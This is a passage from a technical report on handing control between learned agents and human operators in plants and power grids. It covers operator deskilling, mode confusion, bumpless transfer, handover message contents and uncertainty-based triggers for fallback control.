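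Something other than the AI might explain the fall in detection rates. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the study. The clinics took more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure. The doctors may also have been in more of a hurry, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking. The clinics with the highest detection rates beforehand saw the largest falls, which can happen by chance alone. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never received the tool.

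With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. This was lower than their unaided rate before the AI was introduced, but the difference was not statistically significant. The result is hard to interpret because the doctors may have begun searching less carefully both with and without the AI, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

If the fall is real, lack of practice probably didn't cause it, because the doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the tool was off, which is closer to complacency than to atrophy. An operator could react the same way, and regular work without the agent might then not be enough to prevent a decline. Budzyń and colleagues call their own study hypothesis-generating in a letter, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling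 risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, that replies to van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and other correspondents. A later prospective trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, was designed to test for both improvement and decline.

### Skills that new operators never learn

Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result on hand skills holds only for pilots who had already mastered those skills. The same condition applies to control room operators, which is why Bainbridge worried about later generations.

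Svensson, Osvalder and Borell (2024), in *Navigating the Future Control Room*, interviewed 16 specialists in the Nordic countries about the future of nuclear and grid control rooms. Most nuclear operators today start as technicians in the plant and move up to the control room, so they know the equipment before they supervise it. Five interviewees from the nuclear industry wondered how their successors would gain that knowledge, particularly if one person comes to monitor several plants. Grid operators do much of their learning on shift. A grid interviewee in Svensson (2025), *Being in Control*, a thesis that builds on the same interviews, said that operators now train largely by making decisions and will need more separate training if a computer makes the decisions instead.

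People who learn alongside AI don't necessarily learn less. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach et al., 2025) found that trainee doctors who learned with a detection tool later had better quality measures than those who trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so differences between them could easily explain the result. But a tool that points out what a beginner has missed gives immediate feedback, unlike an agent that quietly runs a column. Whether new operators learn from an agent probably depends on whether they have to make their own decisions and find out how good those were.

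### What Nordic operators expect

Six of the 16 specialists raised the loss of the skills and knowledge needed to work without automation, and eleven thought operators might become passive observers. Only three of the 16 worked for a grid operator. For the thesis, Svensson added two interviews and a questionnaire that 15 Nordic grid operators completed. Twelve of the 15 expected more automated tools to make their work more efficient, and nine were optimistic about the tools.

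One of them wondered whether staff would stay in practice with the manual procedures or "forget how to do it without automation". Another expected that operators would have the role of taking over when the tools fail, and wanted more training for rare events. A third said that with more automation, people learn to fix bugs and understand how the algorithms work, but doubted that operators want to learn those skills.

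These are expectations from a small group who chose to answer, and most of the automation they had in mind isn't learned. Their answers can't show how much skill anybody has lost, but they are better evidence about the work itself. The Nordic electricity market is moving from hourly to 15-minute periods, and one operator said that people can't repeat the present manual tasks that often. If so, practising the old procedure would preserve a skill that is too slow to use.

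### Rules on practice

According to *What should I do now?*, refresher training is well established in aviation and shipping, but the chemical industry has no comparable standard. Each chemical company therefore presumably decides for itself whether its operators practise without a learned agent.

Casner and colleagues report that American pilots can go almost two years without flying and still be allowed to fly by sight without passengers, but that the limit for flying on instruments is six months. The stricter limit fits the evidence that thinking skills fade faster. However, both rules only address inactivity, so they don't catch an airline pilot who flies every week with the automation on. A similar rule for control rooms would miss an operator who works every shift beside an agent.

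A useful rule would therefore require practice with the agent off. Van de Sande and colleagues propose this for hospitals, in routine work or in simulation, and would measure performance with and without AI separately. A company can check whether its own training rules include a compulsory exercise in which operators do the agent's job themselves, and whether anyone scores the first attempt.

Operators could practise manual control without the plant losing much of the agent's benefit. Suppose the Yokkaichi plant switched its agent off for one eight-hour shift a month. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, the crew would get 32 rounds of practice, and the plant would lose the agent's steam savings for about 1% of the time. But if five crews took turns (an invented number), each would practise only once every five months. These shifts would refresh routine manual control and some plant knowledge,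 but crews would need a simulator to practise diagnosing rare faults. They could practise the handover itself in joint drills with the agent.

### Which skills operators can give up

Practice takes time, and not every old skill is worth practising. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and focus on other things, as they did with calculators. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if an institution fails to preserve the abilities people need when the automation is absent, degraded or misleading.

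Losing a manual skill is not always dangerous. One test is whether operators could be asked to use the skill when the agent is unavailable. They could if the emergency procedure calls for a return to manual control, even if that rarely happens.

Operators at Yokkaichi need to stay able to adjust the two valves by hand well enough to hold the column within its limits, but they don't need to match the agent's steam consumption. Grid operators can stop searching for the best of many switching strategies if they have a safe one ready and know how to apply it. A company can let operators lose the skill of balancing by hand every 15 minutes only if something else, such as a fallback controller, can do the job. The operators then need to practise running that instead.

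Diagnosis passes the test in almost every case, because a fallback controller handles only the failures its designer foresaw. Operators also need this skill while the agent is still running, since they can't recognise a misleading recommendation without their own idea of what is wrong. Control rooms should therefore preserve diagnosis above other skills, although the pilots' results suggest that it is among the first to fade.

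## Mode confusion and the state in which the plant is handed over

An operator who has kept their manual skills can still take over badly. They may be wrong about what the automation is doing, or the agent may have left the plant in an arrangement they have never run.

### Modes and mode confusion

A mode is a setting that determines how a machine behaves and what an operator's inputs do. Suppose an operator types 60 into the controller of a tank's outlet valve. In automatic mode, the controller adjusts the valve until the tank is 60% full. In manual mode, it opens the valve to 60% and leaves it there, which may empty the tank. Mode confusion is a mismatch between what the operator believes the automation is doing and what it is doing. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* treats the resulting errors as a joint breakdown of person and machine, because they occur only when a person loses track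 of the mode and the same input has different effects in different modes.

Nadine Sarter and David Woods (1995) argued that newer automation had made mode confusion worse. Older machines changed mode only when somebody pressed a button. Later ones also change mode by themselves, for example when they reach a target or to protect equipment, so an operator can lose track of the mode without having touched anything. The typical error is then an omission, because the operator doesn't know there is a reason to step in.

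Their evidence came from having 20 airline pilots abort a take-off in a simulator. Thirteen didn't realise that the automatic throttle was still controlling the engines, and another three knew but failed to act on it. The other four handled the automation correctly, though one of them was following the procedure without understanding why it worked.

### Wrong modes on the grid

Grid control rooms have had similar trouble. The law firm White & Case summarises a 2011 regulatory case about automatic generation control, the system that adjusts generators every few seconds. In its normal mode, the system works to remove this error:

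error = (actual exports − scheduled exports) + β × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

Here β converts a frequency deviation into megawatts. In constant frequency mode, the system ignores exports and uses only the second term. At a company in the Florida region, installing an updated data file left the system in constant frequency mode for six hours of a midnight shift.

The two modes are easy to confuse because they often produce the same result. If exports are on schedule, the first term is zero and the modes agree exactly. If the company exports 100 MW too much while the frequency is correct, the normal mode calls for 100 MW less generation and the other mode calls for no change. The regulator judged the risk minimal because the frequency never strayed too far and staff monitored it throughout. On a busier shift, the same mistake could have continued to send unplanned power across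 the neighbours' lines.

A simpler slip occurred on the day of the 2003 blackout, at the regional coordinator's operations centre. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Electrical Blackouts*, a tool that analysed the state of the network developed a fault at 12:15. The only analyst on duty had fixed it by 13:07 but went to lunch without returning it to automatic mode, in which it ran every five minutes.

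### Checking for mode confusion in advance

Engineers can find some of these mismatches before anyone runs the plant. Degani and Heymann (2002) proposed a formal method and applied it to an airliner's autopilot. The analyst describes the machine as a state machine, a list of its modes and the events that switch it between them. A second state machine represents the operator's picture of the first, based on the manual, the training and the display. The analyst starts both in the same mode, applies every possible event to both, and records each pair of modes that can arise. Any pair that differs in a way that matters for the task is a possible mode confusion. The method also finds buttons that do something the operator doesn't expect, or do nothing when the operator expects an effect.

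A valve might have three modes. In automatic mode, a feedback loop holds the tank's level. In manual mode, the valve stays where the operator puts it. In agent mode, a learned agent moves it. The operator can press AUTO or MANUAL at any time, but AGENT works only when the valve is in automatic mode.

If the agent withdraws while the level sensor is working, the controller switches to automatic. If the sensor has failed, the automatic loop has no reading to use, so the controller switches to manual and holds the valve still. The display reads "AGENT OFF" in both cases, and the operator learned in training that the automatic loop takes over when the agent stops.

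| Event | Actual mode | Operator's picture | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Automatic | Automatic | Yes |
| Operator presses AGENT | Agent | Agent | Yes |
| Agent withdraws because the sensor has failed | Manual | Automatic | No |
| Operator presses AGENT again | Manual | Agent | No |

The plant and the operator's picture of it can each be in one of three modes, which makes nine possible pairs. Only five can occur, namely the three that match and the two mismatches in the table. In both mismatches, nothing is controlling the level, but the operator believes that the loop or the agent is. Pressing MANUAL would end the confusion, but an operator who thinks the valve is under control has no reason to press it. The remedy is to show a separate message for each event, either "AGENT OFF: AUTOMATIC" or "AGENT OFF: VALVE HELD". The operator can then tell which event has happened, and only the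 matching pairs remain.

The check proves a property only of the two models, and real operators may picture the system differently from how the analyst assumed, especially on a night shift. The number of combinations to check also grows quickly. Ten such valves have 59,049 combinations of modes, and pairing each with every possible operator picture gives almost 3.5 billion. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, describe the technique as proof about an "appropriately scaled model", so the analyst has to decide which details to leave out.

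### Bumpless transfer

Even when everybody agrees on the mode, the switch can disturb the process. In a bumpless transfer, the new controller starts with the same output as the old one, so that the valve doesn't jump. A common type of feedback loop sets an outlet valve like this:

opening = K × e + I

Here *e* is how far the level is above its target, and *K* is the gain, which sets how strongly the loop reacts. *I* is a running total that grows while the level is too high and shrinks while it is too low. When the level is on target, *I* alone determines the opening.

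Suppose, with invented figures, that a learned agent has been holding the valve 62% open, which exactly balances the inflow and keeps the tank at its target of 50%. The loop last ran three weeks ago, when the inflow was lower, and its *I* is still 35%. If the agent withdraws and the loop takes over with a gain of 2, the loop calculates 2 × 0 + 35 and closes the valve from 62% to 35% within seconds.

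The tank holds 10 cubic metres, and the fully open valve passes 100 cubic metres an hour, so the level starts rising at 4.5 percentage points a minute. If the loop's integral time (which sets how fast *I* changes) is ten minutes, the level peaks at almost 60% after about six minutes. A high-level alarm set at 58% would sound after about three minutes. While still getting oriented, the operator would have to deal with a disturbance that the handover had caused.

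To prevent this, the idle loop keeps updating its running total to match the valve:

I = current opening − K × e

In the example, *I* would be 62 and the valve would not move. If the level were 3 points above target, *I* would be 56, and the loop would still start at 2 × 3 + 56 = 62%. The manual valve setting has to follow the agent's output too, or switching to manual may return the valve to a position typed weeks ago. Control systems commonly do this tracking between their own modes, but engineers who add an agent have to make sure that the idle loop also tracks the agent's output.

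Matching the valve position doesn't transfer the agent's aim. If the agent was holding the tank at 40% to leave room for a surge, a loop with a target of 50% would take over smoothly and then gradually raise the level, reducing that room. A smooth transfer also removes the jolt that operators would notice, so they depend entirely on the display to learn that the mode has changed.

### Behaviour that changes without a label

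The formal check treats "agent" as a single mode, but a learned agent can behave very differently within that mode. Grid agents often act only when the load on the most heavily loaded line exceeds a certain share of its limit, called the activation threshold. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, found thresholds from 60 to 100%. Such an agent effectively has two modes, waiting and switching, and an operator who doesn't know the threshold can't predict when it will change modes.

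Changing that threshold can also greatly affect the agent's performance. In tests on a simulated grid of 14 substations, agents trained with a threshold of 99% completed 68% of their episodes at that threshold, but none when it was lowered to 80%. An engineer could make this change without altering anything on the operator's screen.

Retraining can have a similar effect overnight. Operators learn what to expect from an agent by watching it, and a new version can make that knowledge wrong. Ordinary software updates give some idea of the risk. NERC's *Loss of Automatic Generation Control During Routine Update* (2020) describes a weekly update that stopped a critical task at one of two redundant control centres and, four minutes later, at the other. The same modified line of code caused both failures, so having a second centre gave no protection.

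PJM (2023), an American grid operator, reports that a new grid model gave generation control set points of zero megawatts. Operators cut pumping load and called power stations to ask for more output, and PJM went back to the old model while it investigated.

Those faults were at least easy to notice, but a retrained agent may run without error and still choose different actions in some situations. Before a new version goes live, engineers could run both versions on the same recorded situations and show operators where their choices differ. The screen should also show which version is running, and the old one should stay available, since going back to it was a quick remedy in the PJM case.

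### Grids far from their usual arrangement

An agent's actions also accumulate. In research simulators, the reference topology connects all the equipment at each substation to the same busbar, a shared conductor. Agents relieve overloaded lines by splitting substations between two busbars. After many such actions, the grid may be in an arrangement that nobody on shift has run.

*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes an example from a competition for simulated grid agents. One of the two best agents sent its last warning 75 minutes before it failed. It then took a long series of switching actions, apparently without any plan, that moved the grid far from the reference topology. The other agent got through the same period with four actions. This example can't show how common such drift is among learned agents, because it covers a single scenario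 and the agent that failed worked largely by rules and simulation.

Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024) provide much more data in *Fault Detection for Agents on Power Grid Topology Optimization*. They ran three agents through 1,662 week-long scenarios, ten times each, on a simulated grid of 118 substations. One never acted. The other two were learned agents, with some added rules, that switched substations when lines came close to their limits. They recorded the state of the grid one step, or five minutes, before each of 39,635 failures. They then used an algorithm to sort the failures into five groups of similar cases, and named each group after its most distinctive feature.

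| Group | All failures | Agent that never acts | The two switching agents | Substations changed (mean) | Lines out (mean) | Load on the fullest line (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed topology | 39% | 10% | 61% and 58% | 5.5 | 0.8 | 103% |
| Disconnected lines | 30% | 56% | 12% and 12% | 0.9 | 3.9 | 143% |
| Lower consumption | 23% | 26% | 19% and 22% | 1.7 | 1.6 | 113% |
| Higher flow on lines | 7% | 7% | 7% and 7% | 3.6 | 2.1 | 124% |
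| Higher generation | 1% | 1% | 1% and 1% | 2.9 | 1.4 | 125% |

The overall figure of 39% understates how often the switching agents failed with a changed topology, because it includes the agent that never acted. For the switching agents alone, the share is about 60%.

These failures don't show that switching was the cause. The agent that never acted failed in 99% of its runs and the other two in about 70%, so switching prevented many more failures than it can have caused. An agent that keeps the grid running longer also has more time to change it. Half of the failures in the changed topology group came after more than 41 hours, the longest median of any group. The group's name is also only approximate, since it includes a tenth of the failures of the agent that never acted.

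The last two columns matter more for a handover. Five minutes before a failure, the changed topology group had the lowest figures of any group, with fewer than one line out on average and the most heavily loaded line only 3% over its limit. An operator who judged danger by overloads and lost lines would find these grids the least worrying of the five groups, although they were just as close to failure. These are averages from a simulator, but they suggest that operators also need to see how far the topology has moved from the one they know.

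### What a handover message should contain

Sarter and Woods repeat three questions that pilots commonly ask about automation (what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next?) and add a fourth: how did we get into this mode? A handover message should answer all four and give the deadline. The example below is for a grid agent that hands over control at 03:00.

| What the operator needs to know | Example (invented) |
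|---|---|
| What is in control now | The agent has stopped. Only you can change the topology. |
| What is wrong, and the deadline | Line 14 is at 108% of its limit and will disconnect at 03:12. |
| What differs from the usual arrangement, and why | Substations B, C, F, H and K are split. The agent split K at 02:50 to relieve line 9. |
| What is unfinished or unavailable | Line 22 is out and can't reconnect before 03:40. |
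| What the agent has ruled out | Restoring K would relieve line 14 but overload line 9. |
| What the agent could not try | It can't change power station output or cut consumption. |

The first two rows take a few seconds to read and should appear first. The other rows shorten the orienting step, and a diagram highlighting the five split substations would probably shorten it more than a list would. The reason for each change matters because an operator who finds K in an odd arrangement may want to restore it at once, which would move the overload to line 9.

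The agent's software can fill in the last two rows only if it records the actions it simulated and rejected, so designers have to plan for this. Switch positions should come from the grid's measurements, since the agent may have ordered a change that never took place. When operators return control to the agent, they need to pass on much the same information.

These contents follow from the failures described above. Only trials with operators could show which rows they use when time is short.

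### Whether to restore a familiar state first

The agent could shorten the message by returning the grid to its reference topology before handing over. Operators know this arrangement and have procedures for it, so they would orient themselves faster. Grid researchers also generally assume it is the most stable arrangement, and many of their agents have a rule for returning to it.

Van der Sar and colleagues tested such a rule on the 14-substation grid. The rule proposed a step towards the reference topology whenever the load on the fullest line was below a threshold. The table shows how many episodes the agents completed when no simulated attacks disconnected lines.

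| Rule active in training | Rule active in the test | Episodes completed |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 78.6% |
| No | Yes, below 95% load | 78.0% |
| Yes, below 90% load | No | 34.0% |
| Yes, below 90% load | Yes, below 95% load | 88.8% |

The rule helped agents that had trained with it but had no effect on those that had not. Agents that trained with the rule and then ran without it performed very badly, probably because they had little practice far from the reference topology. A learned agent may therefore depend on a familiar arrangement as much as an operator does, which is a reason to restore one before giving control back to the agent.

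These results apply to routine operation. The agents used the rule three or four times in an episode, or roughly once per simulated week. When attacks disconnected lines, no agent completed an episode with or without the rule, and the best combination raised the share of time survived only from 5.7% to 6.5%.

Returning to the reference topology during an emergency is much harder. The agent usually split the substations to relieve a line, and undoing this under heavy load can bring the overload back. This is why the rules in the survey apply only when the most heavily loaded line is below 80 to 95% of its limit. In the changed topology failures that Lehna and colleagues recorded, that line averaged 103% of its limit, so the load in a typical case was too high for any of these rules to allow a return. Both of their switching agents included a periodic return to the starting topology, but most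 of their failures still came from changed topologies.

Restoring five substations would also take too long. In the competition simulator, an agent can change one substation every five minutes, so restoring all five would take 25 minutes. In the earlier substation example, the operator had only 12 minutes before the line disconnected.

It is better to restore a familiar state long before a handover, when the grid is lightly loaded. One agent in the survey does this only between three and six in the morning, when the grid tends to be more stable. Once an emergency has begun, the agent should normally leave the arrangement as it is and list how it differs from the familiar one. It could still restore the familiar state if a warning came with a long lead time and simulation showed that every step was safe.

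Operators could also learn more than one arrangement. TenneT's first shortlist of switching strategies gave them a small set to study in advance, and a grid company could restrict an agent to such a set or limit the number of substations it can split. Either limit would rule out some effective actions. The company could run the agent in simulation with and without the limit to measure how much performance is lost, and compare that with the time operators save orienting themselves.

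## How an agent can estimate that it is near its limits

A handover message is useful only if it is sent in time. To decide when to send it, the agent's software needs a measure of how likely the agent is to fail, and a learned agent doesn't have one built in.

### Confident and wrong

Most learned agents are neural networks, which are formulas with thousands or millions of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs are good for the situations in the training data. The formula also produces outputs for every other situation, but training hasn't checked them. Many networks give each possible action a score that looks like a probability. This score comes from the same formula, so a switching action can score 98% even if training never included a grid like the current one.

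Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, warns that learned controllers can take confident but unsafe actions after storm damage, during a heatwave or as cables age. Alcántara and Chatzivasileiadis (2026), in *Trustworthiness Layer for Foundation Models in Power Systems*, measured a similar weakness in a neural network that predicts line loadings. They trained one version only on cases with a single line or transformer out of service and another on cases with one to five out, then tested both on a simulated grid of 24 substations with one to five outages. The version trained on single outages caught 20% of the overloaded lines, and the other caught 90%.

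The narrowly trained version also got worse as conditions moved away from its training, detecting 46% of overloads with one outage but only 14% with five. Unfamiliarity explains only part of the gap, because this version missed more than half of the overloads even with one outage, and it had less than half as much training data. It still gave a specific loading value for every line in every case, without indicating which predictions were bad.

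### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the plant or grid, so more data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the agent's lack of knowledge, typically in situations unlike those it was trained on.

Suppose a grid agent has to decide whether to split a substation. On a gusty evening, a nearby wind farm could be producing anything from 40 to 90 MW half an hour later. The agent has trained on thousands of such evenings, and another thousand would not narrow that range. On a still evening after a storm, the wind is easy to forecast, but two lines are out in a combination that never occurred in training. The agent then has little relevant training on which to base its estimate of what the split will do, though training on that combination in a simulator would improve the estimate.

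When aleatoric uncertainty is high, the agent needs a larger safety margin. It can choose an action that works across the whole range of wind conditions, and it can stay in control because its estimate of the odds is sound. When epistemic uncertainty is high, that estimate may be wrong, so control should pass to something that doesn't depend on the agent's training. An agent that measured only total uncertainty might hand over control on every gusty evening, even though it was coping well.

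Aleatoric uncertainty can still justify a handover if none of the agent's actions is safe across the range of possible outcomes. An operator may have other remedies, such as asking a power station to change its output.

### Asking several networks

A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train an ensemble, a set of networks that learn the same task from different random starting points. The networks learn to give similar answers where training data was plentiful, but their answers tend to diverge where it was sparse. A wider spread of answers therefore indicates greater epistemic uncertainty.

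An ensemble of five networks needs roughly five times the computation of one. Its members can also make the same mistake, because they usually learn from the same simulator. If the simulator has the wrong limit for a line, all five networks will be wrong about that line, and the spread between their outputs will not show the error.

Dropout sampling gets several answers from a single network. The software switches off a random few per cent of the network's units, records the answer, and repeats with a new random selection. Training one network takes less computation than training an ensemble, but its answers are all variations on one solution, whereas separately trained networks may arrive at quite different ones. Zhang combines the two methods. In one test, five networks with four dropout samples each gave 20 predictions for every decision.

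### Predicting a range of outcomes

Many reinforcement learning agents have an actor that chooses the action and a critic that predicts the return, which is the total future reward. An ordinary critic predicts only the average return, while a distributional critic predicts quantiles, such as the value that the return will fall below in 10% of cases.

Training fits these quantiles by penalising errors unequally. For the 10% quantile, a prediction that is too high is penalised nine times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount. The average penalty is therefore lowest when a tenth of the outcomes fall below the critic's prediction.

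The width of the predicted distribution measures aleatoric uncertainty. It does not reliably measure epistemic uncertainty, because in an unfamiliar situation a critic may predict a narrow distribution around the wrong value. An ensemble of distributional critics can estimate both.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to put an interval around each new prediction. It needs a calibration set, which is a set of *n* cases with known outcomes that the model did not train on. For a tolerated error rate α, the basic version works like this:

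error in case i = | actual value − predicted value |

q = the error at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest

interval = new prediction ± q

The interval is guaranteed to contain the actual value with a probability of at least 1 − α. With 99 calibration cases and a tolerated error rate of 10%, *q* is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 6 percentage points of line loading, a prediction of 97% becomes an interval from 91 to 103%, and a conservative tool treats the line as possibly overloaded.

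The method requires the new case to be exchangeable with the 99 old ones, meaning that shuffling all 100 would not change the probabilities. The new case's error is then equally likely to take any place in a ranking of the 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds even if the model is poor, although its intervals will be wide. A grid after a storm is not exchangeable with a year of ordinary days, so the guarantee no longer holds when conditions shift, even though operators need it most then.

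*The Cost of Coverage* (Somers, 2026) tested conformal intervals on forecasts for two British wind farms. The day-ahead intervals contained the actual output close to 90% of the time, as intended. But in 16% of the high-wind periods, the weather forecast had predicted only average wind, and coverage in those cases fell to about 55%.

Calibrating separately for different conditions partly helps. Somers sorted the cases into three ranges of forecast wind speed, which brought coverage to between 87 and 92% when high wind was forecast. This made no difference when the forecast was wrong, because the software then used errors from the wrong group. Software for an agent would have the same problem, since it can choose the right group only if it can identify the grid's situation.

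Other versions widen the intervals after each miss. Somers found that even the best such rule, chosen in hindsight, improved a combined score for width and misses by an average of 3.5% for forecasts half an hour ahead but made it 1% worse for forecasts a day ahead. These rules also adjust to a shift only after it has caused misses.

Prediction intervals can have the right coverage on average and still fail in the cases that matter. Alcántara and Chatzivasileiadis calibrated 90% intervals separately for each line and each number of outages. With these intervals, the narrowly trained model caught 94% of overloads with one outage but only 43% with five. This is probably because the 90% applies to all of a line's cases, most of which are not overloads, so the misses can be concentrated among the overloads. Using the intervals also led to many false alarms, as only 13% of the lines the model flagged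 across all the tests were overloaded.

### Zhang's method

Zhang uses an uncertainty estimate to trigger a transfer of control. The agent runs a simulated distribution network (a local grid that carries power to customers) by setting generator output, battery charging and transformer voltage steps. When its epistemic uncertainty is too high, a fallback optimiser takes over and calculates the cheapest action for the current time step within the network's limits.

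#### Splitting the uncertainty

Each critic, with each dropout sample, predicts a whole distribution of returns. Zhang calculates two numbers from them:

aleatoric = average of Var(P)

epistemic = average of W(P, P\*)²

*P* is one of the predicted distributions, and Var(P) is its variance. *P\** is the average of the predicted distributions, taken quantile by quantile. W is the Wasserstein distance, whose square is the average squared gap between matching quantiles of two distributions. The aleatoric number is large when each critic predicts a wide range of outcomes, and the epistemic number is large when the critics disagree.

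The table applies this to the two evenings above, with three critics and no dropout. The figures are invented, and each critic predicts a bell-shaped distribution of costs.

| Evening | Average cost predicted by each critic | Standard deviation predicted by each | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gusty, familiar grid | 98, 100 and 102 | 30 | 900 | 3 |
| Still, two lines out | 60, 100 and 140 | 10 | 100 | 1,067 |

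The critics predict the same spread within each row, so the two numbers add up to the total variance, which is 903 on the gusty evening and 1,167 on the still one. These totals are fairly close, even though the agent should keep control on the gusty evening and give it up on the still one.

#### Setting the threshold

An epistemic score of 1,067 means nothing by itself, so Zhang sets the threshold from a tolerated miss rate:

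1. Take states that the agent did not train on, and compare its results from each one with those of a near-optimal reference policy.
2. Keep the critical states, in which the agent earns much less reward or breaks the network's limits much more than the reference does.
3. Calculate the epistemic score of the agent's chosen action in each critical state.
4. Set the threshold so that the tolerated share of these scores falls below it.

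During operation, the fallback takes over whenever the score reaches the threshold. With 200 critical states and a tolerated miss rate of 10%, about 20 of those states would score below the threshold, and the agent would stay in control in them.

A company can debate a miss rate more easily than a raw score. However, the rule limits only misses, so the fallback may run very often when the agent would have coped. The miss rate will hold in operation only if future failures resemble the critical states, an assumption much like the one behind conformal prediction. Zhang took the critical states from artificial disturbances such as load surges, lost solar output and price spikes. Scores from separately trained agents are not comparable, so engineers would have to reset the threshold each time they retrained the agent.

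#### Results in simulation

The main tests used a low-voltage network with 907 connection points, where each decision consists of 286 settings. Constraint cost is the penalty for voltages and loads outside their limits, and excess cost is the amount by which the agent's constraint cost exceeds the reference policy's. The last column gives the share of this excess that the fallback removed in critical states.

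| Tolerated miss rate | Episodes in which the fallback ran | Excess constraint cost removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.8% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 61.5% | 88.0% |

Part of this improvement comes from how often the fallback runs. If it ran in the same share of episodes chosen at random, and removed all of the excess in those episodes, it would remove about 76% of the total excess in the first row and 62% in the second. Using the uncertainty score to choose the episodes therefore adds 18 and 26 points, respectively.

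An optimiser can take over in three out of four episodes, but operators could not take over that often. The tests included many deliberately unfamiliar conditions, so the fallback should run less often on ordinary days.

Zhang also compared the epistemic score with simpler methods that measure only how unusual a state is, for example by its distance from the training states. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random unfamiliar episode scores higher than a random familiar one. It was 0.979 for an ensemble of five critics and 0.977 for the best simple method. With each method set to catch 95% of unfamiliar episodes, the ensemble also flagged 7.8% of familiar ones, and the simple method flagged 5.9%. There is therefore little reason to use an ensemble if the aim is only to detect novelty.

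The epistemic score was much better than the simple methods at ranking unfamiliar episodes by how badly the agent performed. Its rank correlation with lost reward was 0.61, compared with about −0.2 for the simple methods, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship. For constraint cost, its correlation was 0.46, compared with at most 0.11 for the simple methods. An unusually quiet Sunday may be unlike anything in the training data and still be easy to handle. The critics' disagreement follows the harm more closely, probably because the critics predict the results of an action.

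The score rose strongly with heavy sensor noise and with real demand data from elsewhere, but only mildly when conditions differed slightly from training. If a plant drifts slowly away from the conditions the agent was trained on, the score might not reach the threshold until late.

### Predicting failure directly

The alternative is a separate model that learns to recognise situations where the agent fails. It doesn't need access to the agent's networks, so it can also work for an agent that partly follows rules. But it needs many examples of failure, which in practice have to come from a simulator.

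Lehna and colleagues built such a predictor from the simulated grid failures they had sorted into groups. They took the grid's state 5, 15 and 25 minutes before each failure, added states the grid had survived, and trained five types of model to tell the four classes apart. The best was a set of decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. It chose the right class in 82% of cases and distinguished survival from failure in 87%.

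They then tested it on 6,036 cases that they call out-of-distribution. As in the main test, the second figure was 87% and the average hit rate across the four classes was 76%. These cases came from the validation environment of the same competition, so they show that the predictor can handle new scenarios of a similar kind, but they are weak evidence about a different grid or a storm unlike any in the simulator.

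The predictor was least certain early on, when a warning would have been most useful. For states 25 minutes before a failure, it still gave survival an average probability of 38%. Five minutes before, it gave the correct class 81%, but that is too late for the substation remedy in the earlier example, which takes nine minutes.

Some failures show no signs that far ahead. The competition included a simulated attacker that disconnected lines, and about a tenth of all failures involved one particular line. Losing it made collapse certain in less than 15 minutes, whatever the agent did. No model could predict that attack from the state of the grid 25 minutes earlier, although a model could predict that the grid would not survive one.

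Of the predictor's 30 most important inputs, 16 measured how long a particular line had been overloaded, which a control room's alarms would normally show too. The predictor may therefore do worse on failures that follow many topology changes, in which the lines were barely overloaded, but Lehna and colleagues do not report accuracy for each type of failure.

A predictor can also be wrong because its model of the grid is wrong. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (2026) proposes tests for this in a related design, where one model predicts grid violations and a learned controller responds to them. The tests add errors to the grid model and noise to the measurements.

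### Why most warnings would be false

Even with a predictor that is 87% accurate, most warnings in a control room would be false alarms, because failures are rare. Sensitivity is the share of imminent failures that trigger a warning, and specificity is the share of safe moments that don't. Suppose both are 87%, the predictor runs every five minutes, and failure is imminent in one step out of 1,000, or about two steps a week. The table covers 100,000 steps, a little less than a year.

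| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure imminent | 87 | 13 | 100 |
| No failure imminent | 12,987 | 86,913 | 99,900 |

Only 87 of the 13,074 warnings, fewer than 1%, are right. The operator would get about 37 false warnings a day and a true one every four days. For half of the warnings to be right at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to be about 99.9%.

Real rates would differ from these. Half of the cases in Lehna and colleagues' test set were failures, and the survivals came from moments when the grid was heavily loaded. Quiet nights should be easier to classify, which would reduce the false warnings. The test also counted a state as a survival even if the grid failed half an hour later, so some of the false warnings may only have been early. But a real transmission grid is close to collapse far less often than twice a week, so an even smaller share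 of warnings would be correct. False warnings would also tend to come in runs, and an operator might treat an hour of them as a single event.

The 87% figure combines both kinds of error, and the balance between them matters a great deal here. Hassouna has released the code and links to the data in *failure_prediction*, so other researchers could calculate sensitivity and specificity separately.

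Uncertainty scores can also produce mostly false alarms when unfamiliar conditions are rare. Zhang's five critics flagged 95% of unfamiliar day-long episodes and 7.8% of familiar ones. If one day in 100 were unfamiliar, only about 11% of the flagged days would be unfamiliar.

### Combining the two approaches

Later work comes from AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. According to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's researchers have worked on failure predictors that follow the grid's wiring and on conformal prediction for epistemic uncertainty. AI4REALNET (2026) lists failure prediction and uncertainty modelling among the functions of its open-source assistant for grid operators.

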